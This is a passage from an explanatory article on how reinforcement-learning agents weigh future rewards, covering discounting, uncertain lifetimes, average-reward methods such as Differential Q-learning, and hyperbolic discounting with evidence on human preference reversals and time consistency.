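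The condition has been awkward to use in later work. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also leaves discounting to the environments but allows negative rewards, so it must separately require that every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which describes a practical version of the test, points out that nobody can tell in practice whether a given program respects the bound. Geometric discounting would avoid this problem, but it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learnt the most. The test therefore returns to a fixed lifetime, using undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length.

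### Language models and checked answers

A language model that learns to solve mathematics problems has a lifetime that its designers know. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as an MDP. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a special action ends the answer. If the model hasn't stopped after H tokens, the process ends the answer. A checking program then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Every other step has a reward of 0.

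The total reward for an attempt is therefore 1 or 0. If the model succeeds with probability p, its expected total is

1·p + 0·(1−p) = p

so the undiscounted return is exactly the probability of success. Averaged over the questions, it is the share that the model can expect to get right on its first attempt, and a policy that maximises one maximises the other. A discount would break this identity. With γ = 0.99 for each token, a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens would count for about 0.00004, and a much shorter guess with a small chance of being right could score higher.

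The plain sum has its own drawback here, because it counts a correct answer the same after 200 tokens as after 20,000. Ayoub and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can lengthen answers, which makes them slower and more expensive, and they train with a mild discount to counter this. The robot's total doesn't depend on when rewards arrive either. A robot with 15 steps can take the long loop first and have 20 by step 10, or take the short loop first and have only 5 by then. Both plans total 25. Treating them as equal is harmless if the owner knows that the robot will last 15 steps and has no use for the money sooner, but not if the robot might break down at step 12.

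### When the lifetime is unknown

Few owners know exactly when their robot will stop, but the robot can still maximise its expected total reward if it has a probability for each possible lifetime.

Let S(t) be the probability that the agent is still alive at step t, and let A(t) be 1 if it is alive then and 0 if it is not. The reward it collects from step k on is

A(k)·r(k) + A(k+1)·r(k+1) + A(k+2)·r(k+2) + …

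For an agent that is alive at step k, the expected value of A(t) is the probability of surviving until t, which is S(t)/S(k). Suppose that the risk of death does not depend on what the agent does or receives. The expected total is then

r(k) + [S(k+1)/S(k)]·r(k+1) + [S(k+2)/S(k)]·r(k+2) + …

where r(t) is the expected reward at step t if the agent is alive. The agent still counts every reward it lives to collect equally, but its uncertainty produces the weights w(k,t) = S(t)/S(k). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the same ratio in continuous time. If the agent is certain to live until step m and no longer, every weight up to m is 1 and the rest are 0, so the known lifetime is a special case. Whatever the survival probabilities, the agent keeps to its plans, because the weights at time k all share the factor 1/S(k).

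Suppose the robot is certain to complete five steps, has some chance q of completing ten, and will never go further. Two short loops give an expected reward of 5 + 5q and one long loop gives 20q, so the long loop is better if q is above 1/3.

This also explains the threshold for a robot that discounts at a constant rate. If the robot has the same probability p of dying at each step, its chance of surviving from step k to step t is (1−p)^(t−k). This is the constant-rate weight with γ = 1−p, so γ⁵ is the chance of surviving five more steps. The robot chooses the long loop when γ⁵ is above 1/3, or when the risk is below about 19.7 per cent per step. If the robot has at most 15 steps, any constant risk below 19.7 per cent also breaks the tie in the 15-step case, and the robot should take the long loop first.

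The assumption that the risk is constant and the agent knows it exactly is a strong one. If the agent knows only that its world is either dangerous or safe, surviving is evidence that the world is safe. Suppose the risk of dying is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent per step. The chance of dying at the first step is then 25.5 per cent. An agent that has survived five steps can be about 97 per cent confident that the risk is 1 per cent, and its chance of dying at the next step has fallen to 2.6 per cent.

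Schultheis and colleagues work this out for a standard family of beliefs about the risk, the gamma distributions, which have two constants, α and β. The expected risk at age t is α/(β+t), and the weights are

w(k,t) = [ (β+k)/(β+t) ]^α

with ages counted from 0. The table takes α = 2 and β = 10, so the expected risk starts at 0.2 per step, and compares the result with a known risk that stays at 0.2.

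| Age of the agent | Delay of the reward | Weight if the risk stays at 0.2 | Weight if the expected risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.000000002 | 0.008 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.83 |

The weights fall more slowly with delay, and the agent becomes more patient as it gets older. Its best action can therefore depend on its age as well as its state, as it does with a known lifetime.

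If α is 1, the weights at birth are 1/(1+t/β), the plain hyperbolic curve. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, credit this result to Sozou (1998). But the expected total reward is finite for every stream of bounded rewards only if α is above 1. If α is 1 or below, the agent is certain to die eventually, yet its expected lifetime is infinite, because it can't rule out a risk of death so small that it would live for an enormously long time. A steady reward of 1 per step then has an infinite expected total, which is the problem that finite lifetimes were supposed to remove.

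The derivation also assumed that the agent can't affect its own risk. Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does. An owner might scrap any robot that has earned nothing by step 8, in which case the robot should begin with the short loop, even if it could otherwise run for years. A fixed list of survival probabilities can't represent this owner, because the robot's chance of reaching step 9 depends on which loop it takes. The designer has to put the risk into the environment, as a state that the robot can never leave and that gives no reward, and then remove it from the weights. If the risk is counted in both places, a robot with a real risk of 1 per cent per step and γ = 0.99 will behave as if the risk were about 2 per cent.

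## Maximising the long-run average reward

A robot that nobody ever switches off has no last step to plan for, and its total reward is infinite. Its average reward per step is still finite, at 1 on the short loop and 2 on the long one. Howard introduced decision problems scored by average reward in 1960, Schwartz proposed one of the first learning methods for them in 1993, and Mahadevan surveyed the field in 1996. Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta has since argued for this formulation. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) call it arguably the most important one for artificial intelligence.

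Proponents of average reward argue that an agent whose work never ends should be judged by the performance it can sustain. A reward counts the same whether it comes now or in a thousand steps, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor or a lifetime. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) mentions uses in airline revenue management, mobile health and recommender systems, all of which run for long periods without a reset.

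Long tasks cause no difficulty on this measure, because lengthening both loops in proportion never changes which one has the higher average. The same lengthening eventually made a robot with γ = 0.99 stop choosing the long loop.

Maximising the long-run average also leads the gambler to test machine B when machine A pays with probability 0.95, whereas even γ = 0.99 was too low to make him do so. B has a one in ten chance of being a machine that pays every time. If he never tests B, he averages 0.95 per pull. If he tests it once and then keeps to the better machine, his expected average is 0.1·1 + 0.9·0.95 = 0.955. The pull he may waste on the test does not affect the long-run average.

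In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) apply the argument to exploration. They want an agent to spread its visits evenly over its whole environment. A discount would limit its planning to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and states further away would count for less only because of their distance.

### Gain

The gain of a policy, g, is the limit of its average expected reward:

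g = the limit, as n grows, of [ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) ] / n

In an MDP with finitely many states, this limit exists for every policy that looks only at the present state. There is a second way to calculate it, which Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, set beside the first. Over a long run, the agent spends a certain share of its time in each state, and

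g = the sum, over states s, of (share of time in s) · (expected reward in s)

A robot that always takes the long loop spends a tenth of its time in each of ten states. Only one of those states gives a reward, so the gain is 20/10 = 2. On the short loop, the gain is 5/5 = 1.

The second formula is more useful for a robot that tosses a coin at the start of each lap. Its average lap takes 7.5 steps, and half of its laps end with each reward. It therefore spends 1/15 of its time in the last state of each loop, for a gain of 5/15 + 20/15, or about 1.67. This is higher than 1.5, the midpoint of the two loops' gains, because the robot spends two thirds of its time in the long loop.

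The best gain can depend on where the agent starts. If an environment has two parts and the agent can't move between them, each part has its own best gain. Most of the theory rules this out by assuming that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from any states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The two-loop example meets this condition, since every state leads back to the start.

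### Bias and the optimality equation

Gain alone does not tell the robot what to do next. Every state on the long loop has the same gain, but a robot one step away from the reward is better off than one that has just set out. Bias measures this advantage. The bias of a state, b(s), is the expected total by which the rewards from that state on exceed or fall short of the gain:

b(s) = [ r(1) − g ] + [ r(2) − g ] + [ r(3) − g ] + …

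where r(1) is the expected reward on the first step from s.

For a robot at the start of the long loop, the running total goes −2, −4, −6, down to −18, then returns to 0 when the reward of 20 arrives, and the cycle repeats. Because this total never settles, the bias is defined as its long-run average, which is −9. One step before the reward, the bias is 9. The difference of 18 equals nine steps of reward at 2 per step.

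The first term of the sum is the immediate reward minus the gain, and the rest is the bias of the next state. Moving g to the other side and letting the agent take the best action gives the average-reward optimality equation:

g + b(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s,a) + (expected b of the next state) ]

No policy can have a gain above the g that solves this equation. Whatever the agent does in state s, its expected reward plus the expected bias of the next state is at most g + b(s). Applying this n times shows that its expected total reward over n steps, plus the expected bias of the state it ends in, is at most n·g + b(s). Dividing by n shows that its expected average reward is at most g plus a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, because a finite set of biases is bounded. If the agent always takes a maximising action, each inequality becomes an equality, so its gain is exactly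 g.

Adding the same number to every bias leaves the equation true, so the start of the two loops can have bias 0. There is no choice to make once the robot is on a loop. Adding up the equation along the four remaining steps of the short loop gives its first state a bias of 5 − 4g, and the same calculation over nine steps gives the first state of the long loop a bias of 20 − 9g. At the start, the equation is therefore

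g = max( 5 − 4g, 20 − 9g )

or, after subtracting g from both sides,

0 = max( 5 − 5g, 20 − 10g )

The only solution is g = 2, with the long loop as the best action. Each loop's reward can be compared with what the robot would earn in the same number of steps at the gain of 2 per step. The short loop takes 5 steps and earns 5, which is 5 less than the 10 it would earn at that rate. The long loop takes 10 steps and earns 20, which equals that rate.

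Howard's method, policy iteration, finds this answer by trying policies in turn. Suppose the robot begins with the short loop, which has a gain of 1. The method subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, which leaves the short loop with a total of 0 and the long loop with a total of 10, so the robot switches to the long loop. The method then subtracts the long loop's gain, 2, at each step instead. No loop now has a positive total, so the method stops.

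The sweeps that solve the Bellman equation work less well here, because there is no γ to shrink the gap between two guesses. If the guesses differ by 3 in every state, they still differ by 3 after any number of sweeps. The values also grow without limit, by about g per sweep, and may still oscillate after that growth is subtracted. The robot's best totals for 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps were 5, 20, 25 and 40, and subtracting 2 per step leaves −5, 0, −5 and 0. Relative value iteration stops the growth by subtracting an estimate of the gain at each sweep. Schweitzer's 1971 version also damps the oscillation by moving each value only part of the way to its new value.

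Researchers are still studying how fast such sweeps converge. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that the error shrinks by a constant factor, as it does with a discount, if there is only one best policy and that policy settles into a single set of recurring states. The result also needs some condition that rules out strict cycles, because plain sweeps move an error around the robot's long loop without shrinking it.

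### Learning gain and bias together

A robot that doesn't know the layout can learn both quantities as it goes. Differential Q-learning, the method of Wan, Naik and Sutton, keeps a table with a number Q(s,a) for each state and action and one further number, G, its estimate of the best gain. After the robot takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in a new state, the method calculates an error:

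δ = r − G + (largest Q in the new state) − Q(s,a)

It then adds α·δ to Q(s,a) and η·α·δ to G, where α is a small step size and η sets how fast G changes compared with the table.

Suppose that every number starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the robot has just finished its first long loop. The reward is 20, so δ = 20 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 20. The number for the loop's last step rises to 2, and G rises to 1. The robot now tries the short loop. Its first step brings no reward, so δ = 0 − 1 + 0 − 0 = −1. The number for "short loop" at the start falls to −0.1, and G falls to 0.95. The action's number falls because a reward of 0 is less than G, the robot's estimate of its average reward per step, which was 1.

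Learning stops when δ is 0 on average for every state and action, which is the optimality equation. At that point G is 2, and the number for the short loop is 5 below the number for the long one. The table's overall level depends on the starting values. Each update changes G by η times the change in the table's total, so with these starting values the total must end at 2/0.5 = 4. All 15 numbers would then settle 5.4 below the values they have when the bias of the start is 0. This offset doesn't affect which actions the robot chooses, because the robot only compares them with each other.

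Averaging the rewards a robot receives while it is still experimenting estimates the gain of its experimental behaviour rather than that of the best policy. If it tosses a coin at the start, for example, the average is about 1.67 per step. Because δ includes the largest Q in the new state, G can converge to 2, the best policy's gain, even while the robot keeps tossing the coin.

An older method, RVI Q-learning, does not estimate the gain separately. It uses a function of the table instead, such as the entry for one chosen state and action. Wan, Naik and Sutton compared the two methods on a queue of customers for ten servers, where serving a customer gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and the agent accepts or rejects the next customer. Over runs of 80,000 steps, both methods typically raised the average reward from about 2.2 per step, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6, close to the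 best possible 2.7. But RVI Q-learning did badly when the chosen entry belonged to a rare situation, such as all ten servers being free. To choose a good entry, a designer needs to know which situations are common under the best policy, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn. Differential Q-learning worked about equally well over a wide range of settings.

### What the proofs guarantee

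Wan, Naik and Sutton proved that, with probability 1, Differential Q-learning finds the best gain and a policy that achieves it. They assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the biases in the optimality equation are unique up to a constant. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state forever, and no state-action pair may become infinitely rarer than another.

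The uniqueness assumption fails most easily. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by staying in either of two rooms and nothing on a step when it changes rooms. The best gain is 1. The optimality equation holds for any two biases that differ by at most 1, because the difference then never exceeds the reward lost by moving. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) dropped the assumption, and Wan, Yu and Sutton extended the theory by analysing the solutions to which the values in the table converge. In such cases the table approaches a set of solutions and may not settle on one, but every solution in the set yields a best policy.

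Their conditions on the learning process are still stricter than those for discounted Q-learning, which only has to update every entry infinitely often with suitably shrinking steps. Because there is no contraction, the updates must also be spread evenly over the table. An agent satisfies this with step sizes such as 1/n if it eventually experiments in a fixed way and keeps reaching every entry.

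These theorems describe what eventually happens. Others give the amount of data an agent needs, and in most of them that amount depends on the span, the difference between the largest and smallest bias under the best policy. In the two-loop example, the biases run from 0 to 18 on the long loop and from −3 to 3 on the rest of the short loop, so the span is 21. A large span means that some states are much worse than others, so an agent can take a long time to recover from a mistake.

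Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, study an agent with a simulator that can produce a sample of what follows any action in any state. They assume a weakly communicating MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. To estimate the best gain to within ε, their version of Q-learning needs about

(number of states) · (number of actions) · (span/ε)³

samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error thus takes eight times as much data. Finding a policy whose gain is within ε of the best is harder, and the exponent rises from 3 to 5. By their account, Lee and colleagues had already brought it down to 2 for this second task in 2025, with a more complicated method that reuses earlier samples to reduce noise. No method can need fewer than about span/ε² samples for each state and action, so not much room for improvement is left.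 The attraction of the 2026 result is that it applies to ordinary Q-learning, with only the schedules for the step size and for a temporary discount factor chosen with care.

In a simulator, an agent's mistakes have no lasting consequences. In *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, Hong and Tewari (2025) consider an agent that must instead learn in one uninterrupted run. The number of states may be infinite, but rewards and transition probabilities must be linear functions of d known features. The regret of their algorithm after T steps is at most about span·√(d³T), so the bound on the average loss per step halves when the run is four times as long. The agent must know the span or an upper limit on it. The optimality equation must also have a solution with the same gain for every state, which limits the guarantee to worlds where the agent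 can recover from its mistakes. If the robot could fall down a staircase and never get back up, one fall would reduce its reward by 2 at every later step, and no learning method could make up for that.

Large applications need a neural network in place of the table, and the convergence theorems for Differential Q-learning do not cover that case. There is some experimental evidence that maximising gain can still work. Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy so that the update is guaranteed to be an improvement. The guarantee for discounted reward becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1, so they derived one for gain that depends on how many steps the agent typically needs to reach one state from another. In tests on simulated robots, their version clearly outperformed ordinary TRPO on the most difficult tasks.

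### When the average gives too little guidance

The reward from any finite stretch of steps, however long, leaves the gain unchanged because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the agent's long-run performance overshadows it. A robot that takes the short loop a million times and then switches to the long one has a gain of 2, the same as a robot that takes the long loop from the start, even though it stays 5 million behind in total reward forever.

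One reply is that the shortfall is negligible in an endless life, since after 5 billion steps it amounts to 0.001 per step. This is true, but it is reassuring only if the robot will last that long. An owner who expects it to last 10 million steps should have it maximise reward over that lifetime instead. A better reply is that bias can break the tie between policies with equal gain, because each needless short loop lowers the robot's total reward by 5.

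The gambler needs this tie-breaker too. His expected average is 0.955 whether he tests machine B today or after a million pulls, so maximising gain doesn't require him to test it by any particular time, but if he always puts the test off he will average only 0.95. With bias as the second criterion, he tests B at once, because each pull of delay loses him an expected 0.005 in reward.

Some streams of reward have no long-run average at all. Hutter gives the example of a stream that pays 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight and so on, with each run twice as long as the last:

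1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …

The average is 1/3 after 3 steps, 5/7 after 7 and 1/3 again after 15. It keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3 for ever, because each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined.

An agent in an ordinary MDP could produce this stream by moving between a room that gives reward and one that doesn't, staying twice as long each time. Many authors therefore define gain by the lower limit of the average, which here is 1/3. In finite MDPs, this choice doesn't change the highest achievable gain. Wan, Yu and Sutton cite a result that some policy depending only on the present state has a true limit at least as high as the upper limit of any other policy, even one that uses the whole history. In the two-room example, that policy is to stay in the room that gives reward. In an environment that depends on the whole history, there may be no such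 policy.

### The lazy immortal

Hutter's best-known objection concerns an agent that can wait, which gives no reward, or collect. If it first collects at step k, it receives a reward of (k−1)/k and nothing after that. The reward is 1/2 at step 2, 9/10 at step 10 and 99/100 at step 100.

An agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m to collect its reward. If the designer avoids choosing m by letting it grow without limit, the best time to collect also grows without limit, and the resulting agent waits for ever. It receives 0, although it could have received a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

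Maximising gain neither requires this behaviour nor rules it out. A single reward adds nothing to a long-run average, so every policy in the example has a gain of 0. Bias, the usual tie-breaker, doesn't identify a best policy either. With a gain of 0, the bias is the total reward, and whatever step the agent picks, the next one would give slightly more.

In a second example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent loses more than a single reward through laziness. An agent that works for s days in a row, at no reward, can then take s² days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the working period, and in the limit the agent never takes a day off.

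The problem here comes from how the designer took the limit. An agent that repeatedly works for 10 days and then rests for 100 has a gain of about 0.91. If it makes each working period a day longer than the last, its gain is 1, the highest possible. Working for ever has a gain of 0, so an agent that compares whole policies by their gain would never choose it. But an agent that follows the first steps of the best plan for a finite lifetime, as that lifetime grows without limit, would work for ever.

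The wait-or-collect example can't be answered in this way, but it depends on a reward that keeps improving for ever. A finite MDP can't represent such a reward, because the state would have to record the step number. Where the reward does keep improving, an agent needs some impatience to decide when to collect. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, an agent at step 3 prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 0.9 times 3/4, or 0.675, and collecting now gives 0.667. At step 4, waiting is worth 0.9 times 4/5, or 0.72, so the agent collects its 0.75.

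## Discounting by delay, and agents that change their plans

An agent can be impatient without discounting at a constant rate. Psychologists and economists often describe people and animals with hyperbolic weights, which fall steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently afterwards. An agent deciding at time k gives a reward at time t the weight

w(k,t) = 1 / (1 + κ·(t−k))

where κ sets how impatient it is. If κ is 0.2 per day, moving a reward from today to tomorrow takes away a sixth of its weight, but moving it from day 30 to day 31 takes away less than 3 per cent. Because the weight depends only on the delay, the agent starts again at the top of the same curve every day. A one-day wait that hardly mattered a month ahead matters a great deal when it is about to begin, and the agent may then drop its plan.

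### How a preference reverses

Lattimore and Hutter give a typical case. Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars at once than 110 the next day. An agent with hyperbolic weights prefers the larger sum a month ahead if

110 / (1 + 31κ) > 100 / (1 + 30κ)

110 + 3300κ > 100 + 3100κ

10 + 200κ > 0

which is true for every positive κ. When the 100 dollars are available at once, the agent takes them if 100 > 110/(1+κ), that is, if κ is above 0.1. Every agent with κ above 0.1 therefore plans to wait and then doesn't.

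The same algebra shows that when the smaller sum is D days away, the agent prefers the larger one as long as D is greater than 10 − 1/κ. With κ = 0.2, it is indifferent when five days remain and prefers the 100 dollars after that. An agent with a constant discount factor γ compares 100 with 110γ whatever D is, so it never switches.

Unpleasant tasks produce the opposite change. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* repeats an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone must choose between spending seven hours on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February most people would choose the seven hours, but as 1 April approaches they are inclined to put the job off. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.02 per day fit this pattern. On 1 February the two tasks count as 3.21 and 3.25 hours of immediate work, so the earlier one is slightly better.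 On 1 April they count as 7 and 6.25 hours, so the person postpones.

### Evidence from people and animals

The reversal is easy to produce in an experiment. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* describes a test in which 36 people chose between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. The experimenters varied both delays but kept the difference between them fixed. As the delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller.

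Other studies estimate the whole discount curve by asking people what delayed sum they would value as much as a given sum paid now. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, calculates discount rates from one set of answers that fall from 277 to 139 to 63 per cent as the delay lengthens. With constant-rate discounting, all three rates would be equal. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, fitted curves to individual young adults' choices between hypothetical sums and found that hyperbola-like curves fitted better than constant-rate ones. Fedus and colleagues cite similar findings for monkeys, rats and pigeons.

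These results concern how people compare near and distant rewards. They don't show whether people also abandon their plans, which an experimenter can learn only by asking the same people again later. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, remarked that every experiment he knew of had taken place at a single point in time.

Ten years later, Halevy (2015) published *Time Consistency*, which followed first-year economics students over several weeks. The students chose between 100 dollars at once and various sums, from 99 to 110 dollars, a week later. They also chose between 100 dollars in four weeks and the same range of sums in five. Four weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers, they chose again between 100 dollars at once and a larger sum in a week. A coin toss decided whether the old or the new choices counted for payment, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.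 Halevy recruited them from weekly classes so that collecting delayed money would take no extra effort and they could trust him to pay.

More than half of the students kept to their earlier choices, though a quarter of these had treated near and distant delays differently. About half of the students who changed their minds had treated near and distant delays alike at any one sitting, so hyperbolic weights can't explain their changes. Halevy suggests that some of them may have needed cash unexpectedly.

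A person's preferences are time-invariant if they depend on how far away each payment is and not on the calendar date. Halevy also proves that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third, which explains how such combinations can occur. Someone who violates stationarity must therefore either change plans or have preferences that shift with the date. A formula based only on delay assumes that preferences do not shift with the date, and many of Halevy's students did not fit that assumption.

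The curve may reflect mistakes rather than a preference. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue in *Complexity and Time* that people find delayed payments hard to value and make systematic errors. In their experiments, the hyperbolic pattern was strongest among people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the problems were made more complex. The pattern was nearly identical when people valued immediate payments whose description called for similar arithmetic. Impatience can't explain those answers because they involved no delay, so at least part of the curve in ordinary experiments probably comes from errors of calculation.

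Halevy describes two further alternatives. Daniel Read found that people discount more in total when a period is divided into shorter ones, which would make discounting over short delays look disproportionately steep. Ariel Rubinstein proposed that people ignore differences that seem small. On his account, 30 days and 31 days look alike, so people choose by the amount of money, but today and tomorrow look different. The experiments are good evidence that people discount short delays more steeply than a constant rate allows, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula or for the claim that people who discount by it will break their plans.

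### Averaging constant-rate discounters

Hyperbolic weights can arise from constant rates. Suppose that a large group of agents each discounts at a constant rate λ, so that each gives a reward d steps away the weight e^(−λd). The rates vary across the group according to an exponential distribution with mean κ, which makes low rates more common than high ones. The group's average weight is

average = ∫ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λd) dλ, over all λ from 0 upwards

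average = (1/κ) · 1/(1/κ + d) = 1/(1 + κd)

which is exactly the hyperbolic weight. A group of two is enough to show why the average falls more slowly at long delays. If one agent has γ = 0.5 and the other γ = 0.99, their average weight falls by about 25 per cent over the first step. By the tenth step the impatient agent's weight has almost vanished, so the average follows the patient agent and falls by only about 1 per cent per step.

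Fedus and colleagues use this to build a learning agent with hyperbolic weights. Such weights do not give a Bellman equation of the usual form, but each constant rate in the mixture does. A program can therefore learn separate values for each of several discount factors and add them in the right proportions. This identity holds for a fixed policy, but the best policy for the mixture need not be the best for any of the discount factors in it.

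They tested the method on a problem called Pathworld, in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each run the agent faces a constant risk of dying at every step. The agent doesn't know the size of this risk, which is drawn anew for each run from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The expected reward on path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05·i²), so a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 would be worth 1.67. An agent with γ = 0.975, which the team had tuned to pick the best path, would value it at only 0.80. Across the paths in the test, the hyperbolic agent's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. With double the correct κ, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.493 but was still lower than that of any single discount factor.

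The method also outperformed Rainbow, a strong learning program, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a second version, which learned the same range of values but acted on those for only one discount factor, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time scales at once, so it isn't evidence that hyperbolic preferences suit these games.

Brains may also contain a mixture of discount factors. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model from many small agents, each with its own discount factor, and showed that together they discount hyperbolically. Brief rises in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, are thought to signal errors in predicting reward. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, these signals work on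 different time scales in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. They are slowest in the ventral part and fastest in the dorsolateral part, and the discounting of future reward varies in the same order. A range of time scales is necessary for the averaging explanation but doesn't prove it, since the brain might use each scale for a different task.

### Uncertainty about risk

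The distribution of rates can also describe a single agent's beliefs. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) analyses an agent that is unsure of its risk of death. If its beliefs about that risk follow an exponential distribution, the agent starts out with hyperbolic weights.

Like any agent that weights rewards by its chance of surviving to collect them, it keeps to its plans, provided that it learns from having survived. Take an expected risk of 0.2 per day, so that the chance of surviving until day t is S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t). If the agent is still alive on day 30, its chance of surviving one more day is

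S(31)/S(30) = 7/7.2 ≈ 0.972

and 110 dollars tomorrow are worth about 107 dollars to it. It waits, as it planned to. An agent that restarts the original curve on day 30 uses 1/1.2, or 0.833, values the 110 dollars at about 92 and takes the 100. It acts as if it had learned nothing from a month of survival. On day 0 the two agents would give the same answers to every question about the future, so an experiment that takes place on one day can't distinguish them.

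Doubt about a promise works in the same way. Halevy imagines two types of promise, those that are kept and those that are not. Suppose someone thinks that one promise in ten will not be kept. The person prefers 100 dollars in hand to 110 promised for tomorrow, because the promise is worth 99. But the person chooses 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 in 30, because both depend on the same promise. If the money is there on day 30, the person learns that the promise is the kind that is kept, and still prefers to wait for the 110. Halevy shows more generally that an agent which updates its beliefs correctly keeps its plans if and only if it discounts for delay, apart from the risk, at a constant rate.

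Dasgupta and Maskin agree that Sozou's model can't explain why people spend their Christmas savings in summer or postpone their tax returns. They also argue that such a person should become more determined to carry out the plan, because surviving lowers the estimated risk. On the calculation above, however, the agent's determination stays the same. The ratio S(31)/S(30) was 0.972 on day 0 too, because the comparison between the two days always assumed survival until day 30.

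Their own explanation is that rewards sometimes arrive early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush, due to ripen on day 5 and worth 10, or a blackberry bush, due on day 10 and worth 14. Crows may eat the fruit first, at a constant rate of 0.1 per day. Each bush also has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on each day before its due date. At first the blackberries are worth 7.0 to the bird and the raspberries 6.5, partly because the blackberries may well ripen early. If neither bush has ripened by day 4, the blackberries have fewer days left in which to ripen early. They are now worth 8.7 and the raspberries 9.1, so the bird should switch to the raspberry bush.

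A plan that allowed for every outcome would have included the bird's switch, so its reversal of preference is not a mistake. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals urges that suit such cases but mislead them when the timing of rewards is unusual. They also cite experiments in which pigeons learned to commit in advance to the larger reward.

### Putting off the better choice for ever

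An agent that really does restart its curve can do badly in the two-loop example. The plain hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the robot needs a version with a power above 1, such as 1/(1 + 0.5·delay)². From the start, its options compare as follows:

| Plan | Weighted sum of rewards |
|---|---|
| Short loop once, then the long loop for ever | 1.24 |
| Long loop for ever | 1.15 |
| Short loop for ever | 1.01 |

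No other sequence of loops beats the plan in the top row, so the robot takes the short loop, intending to switch to the long one afterwards. When it gets back to the start, it faces the same choice with the same weights and again decides on one last short loop, so it never takes the long one. Judged by its initial weights, it ends up with 1.01, but it would have had 1.15 if its owner had blocked the short loop before it set out. A robot that could foresee its own behaviour would accept the block, and would most prefer one that started after the first lap. Robert Strotz noted that some people make a similar arrangement by putting their Christmas money in accounts from which they can't withdraw it early.

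A moving window can cause an even worse delay. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one and ignores everything later. It can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 the agent prefers to wait and collect 2/3. At step 2 its window includes the 3/4, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 would collect after a few steps, as in Hutter's wait-or-collect example.

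In the two-loop example, a robot with a moving window of 5 to 9 steps sees only the short loop's reward and always takes that loop. With 10 to 14 steps, it always takes the long loop. With 15 to 19 steps, it can fit in one of each, for a total reward of 25 in either order. If it settles ties in favour of the short loop, it always plans to take the long loop next but never does. An agent that keeps its plans loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good plans, but for an agent that doesn't keep them, the way it settles ties can halve the reward it collects over time.

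Programs that play board games often use a moving window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because most such games don't offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plans

Lattimore and Hutter identify exactly which weights are safe. An agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each time k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

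w(k,t) = α(k) · w(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent's later weights must be a rescaled copy of the weights it gave the same dates at the beginning.

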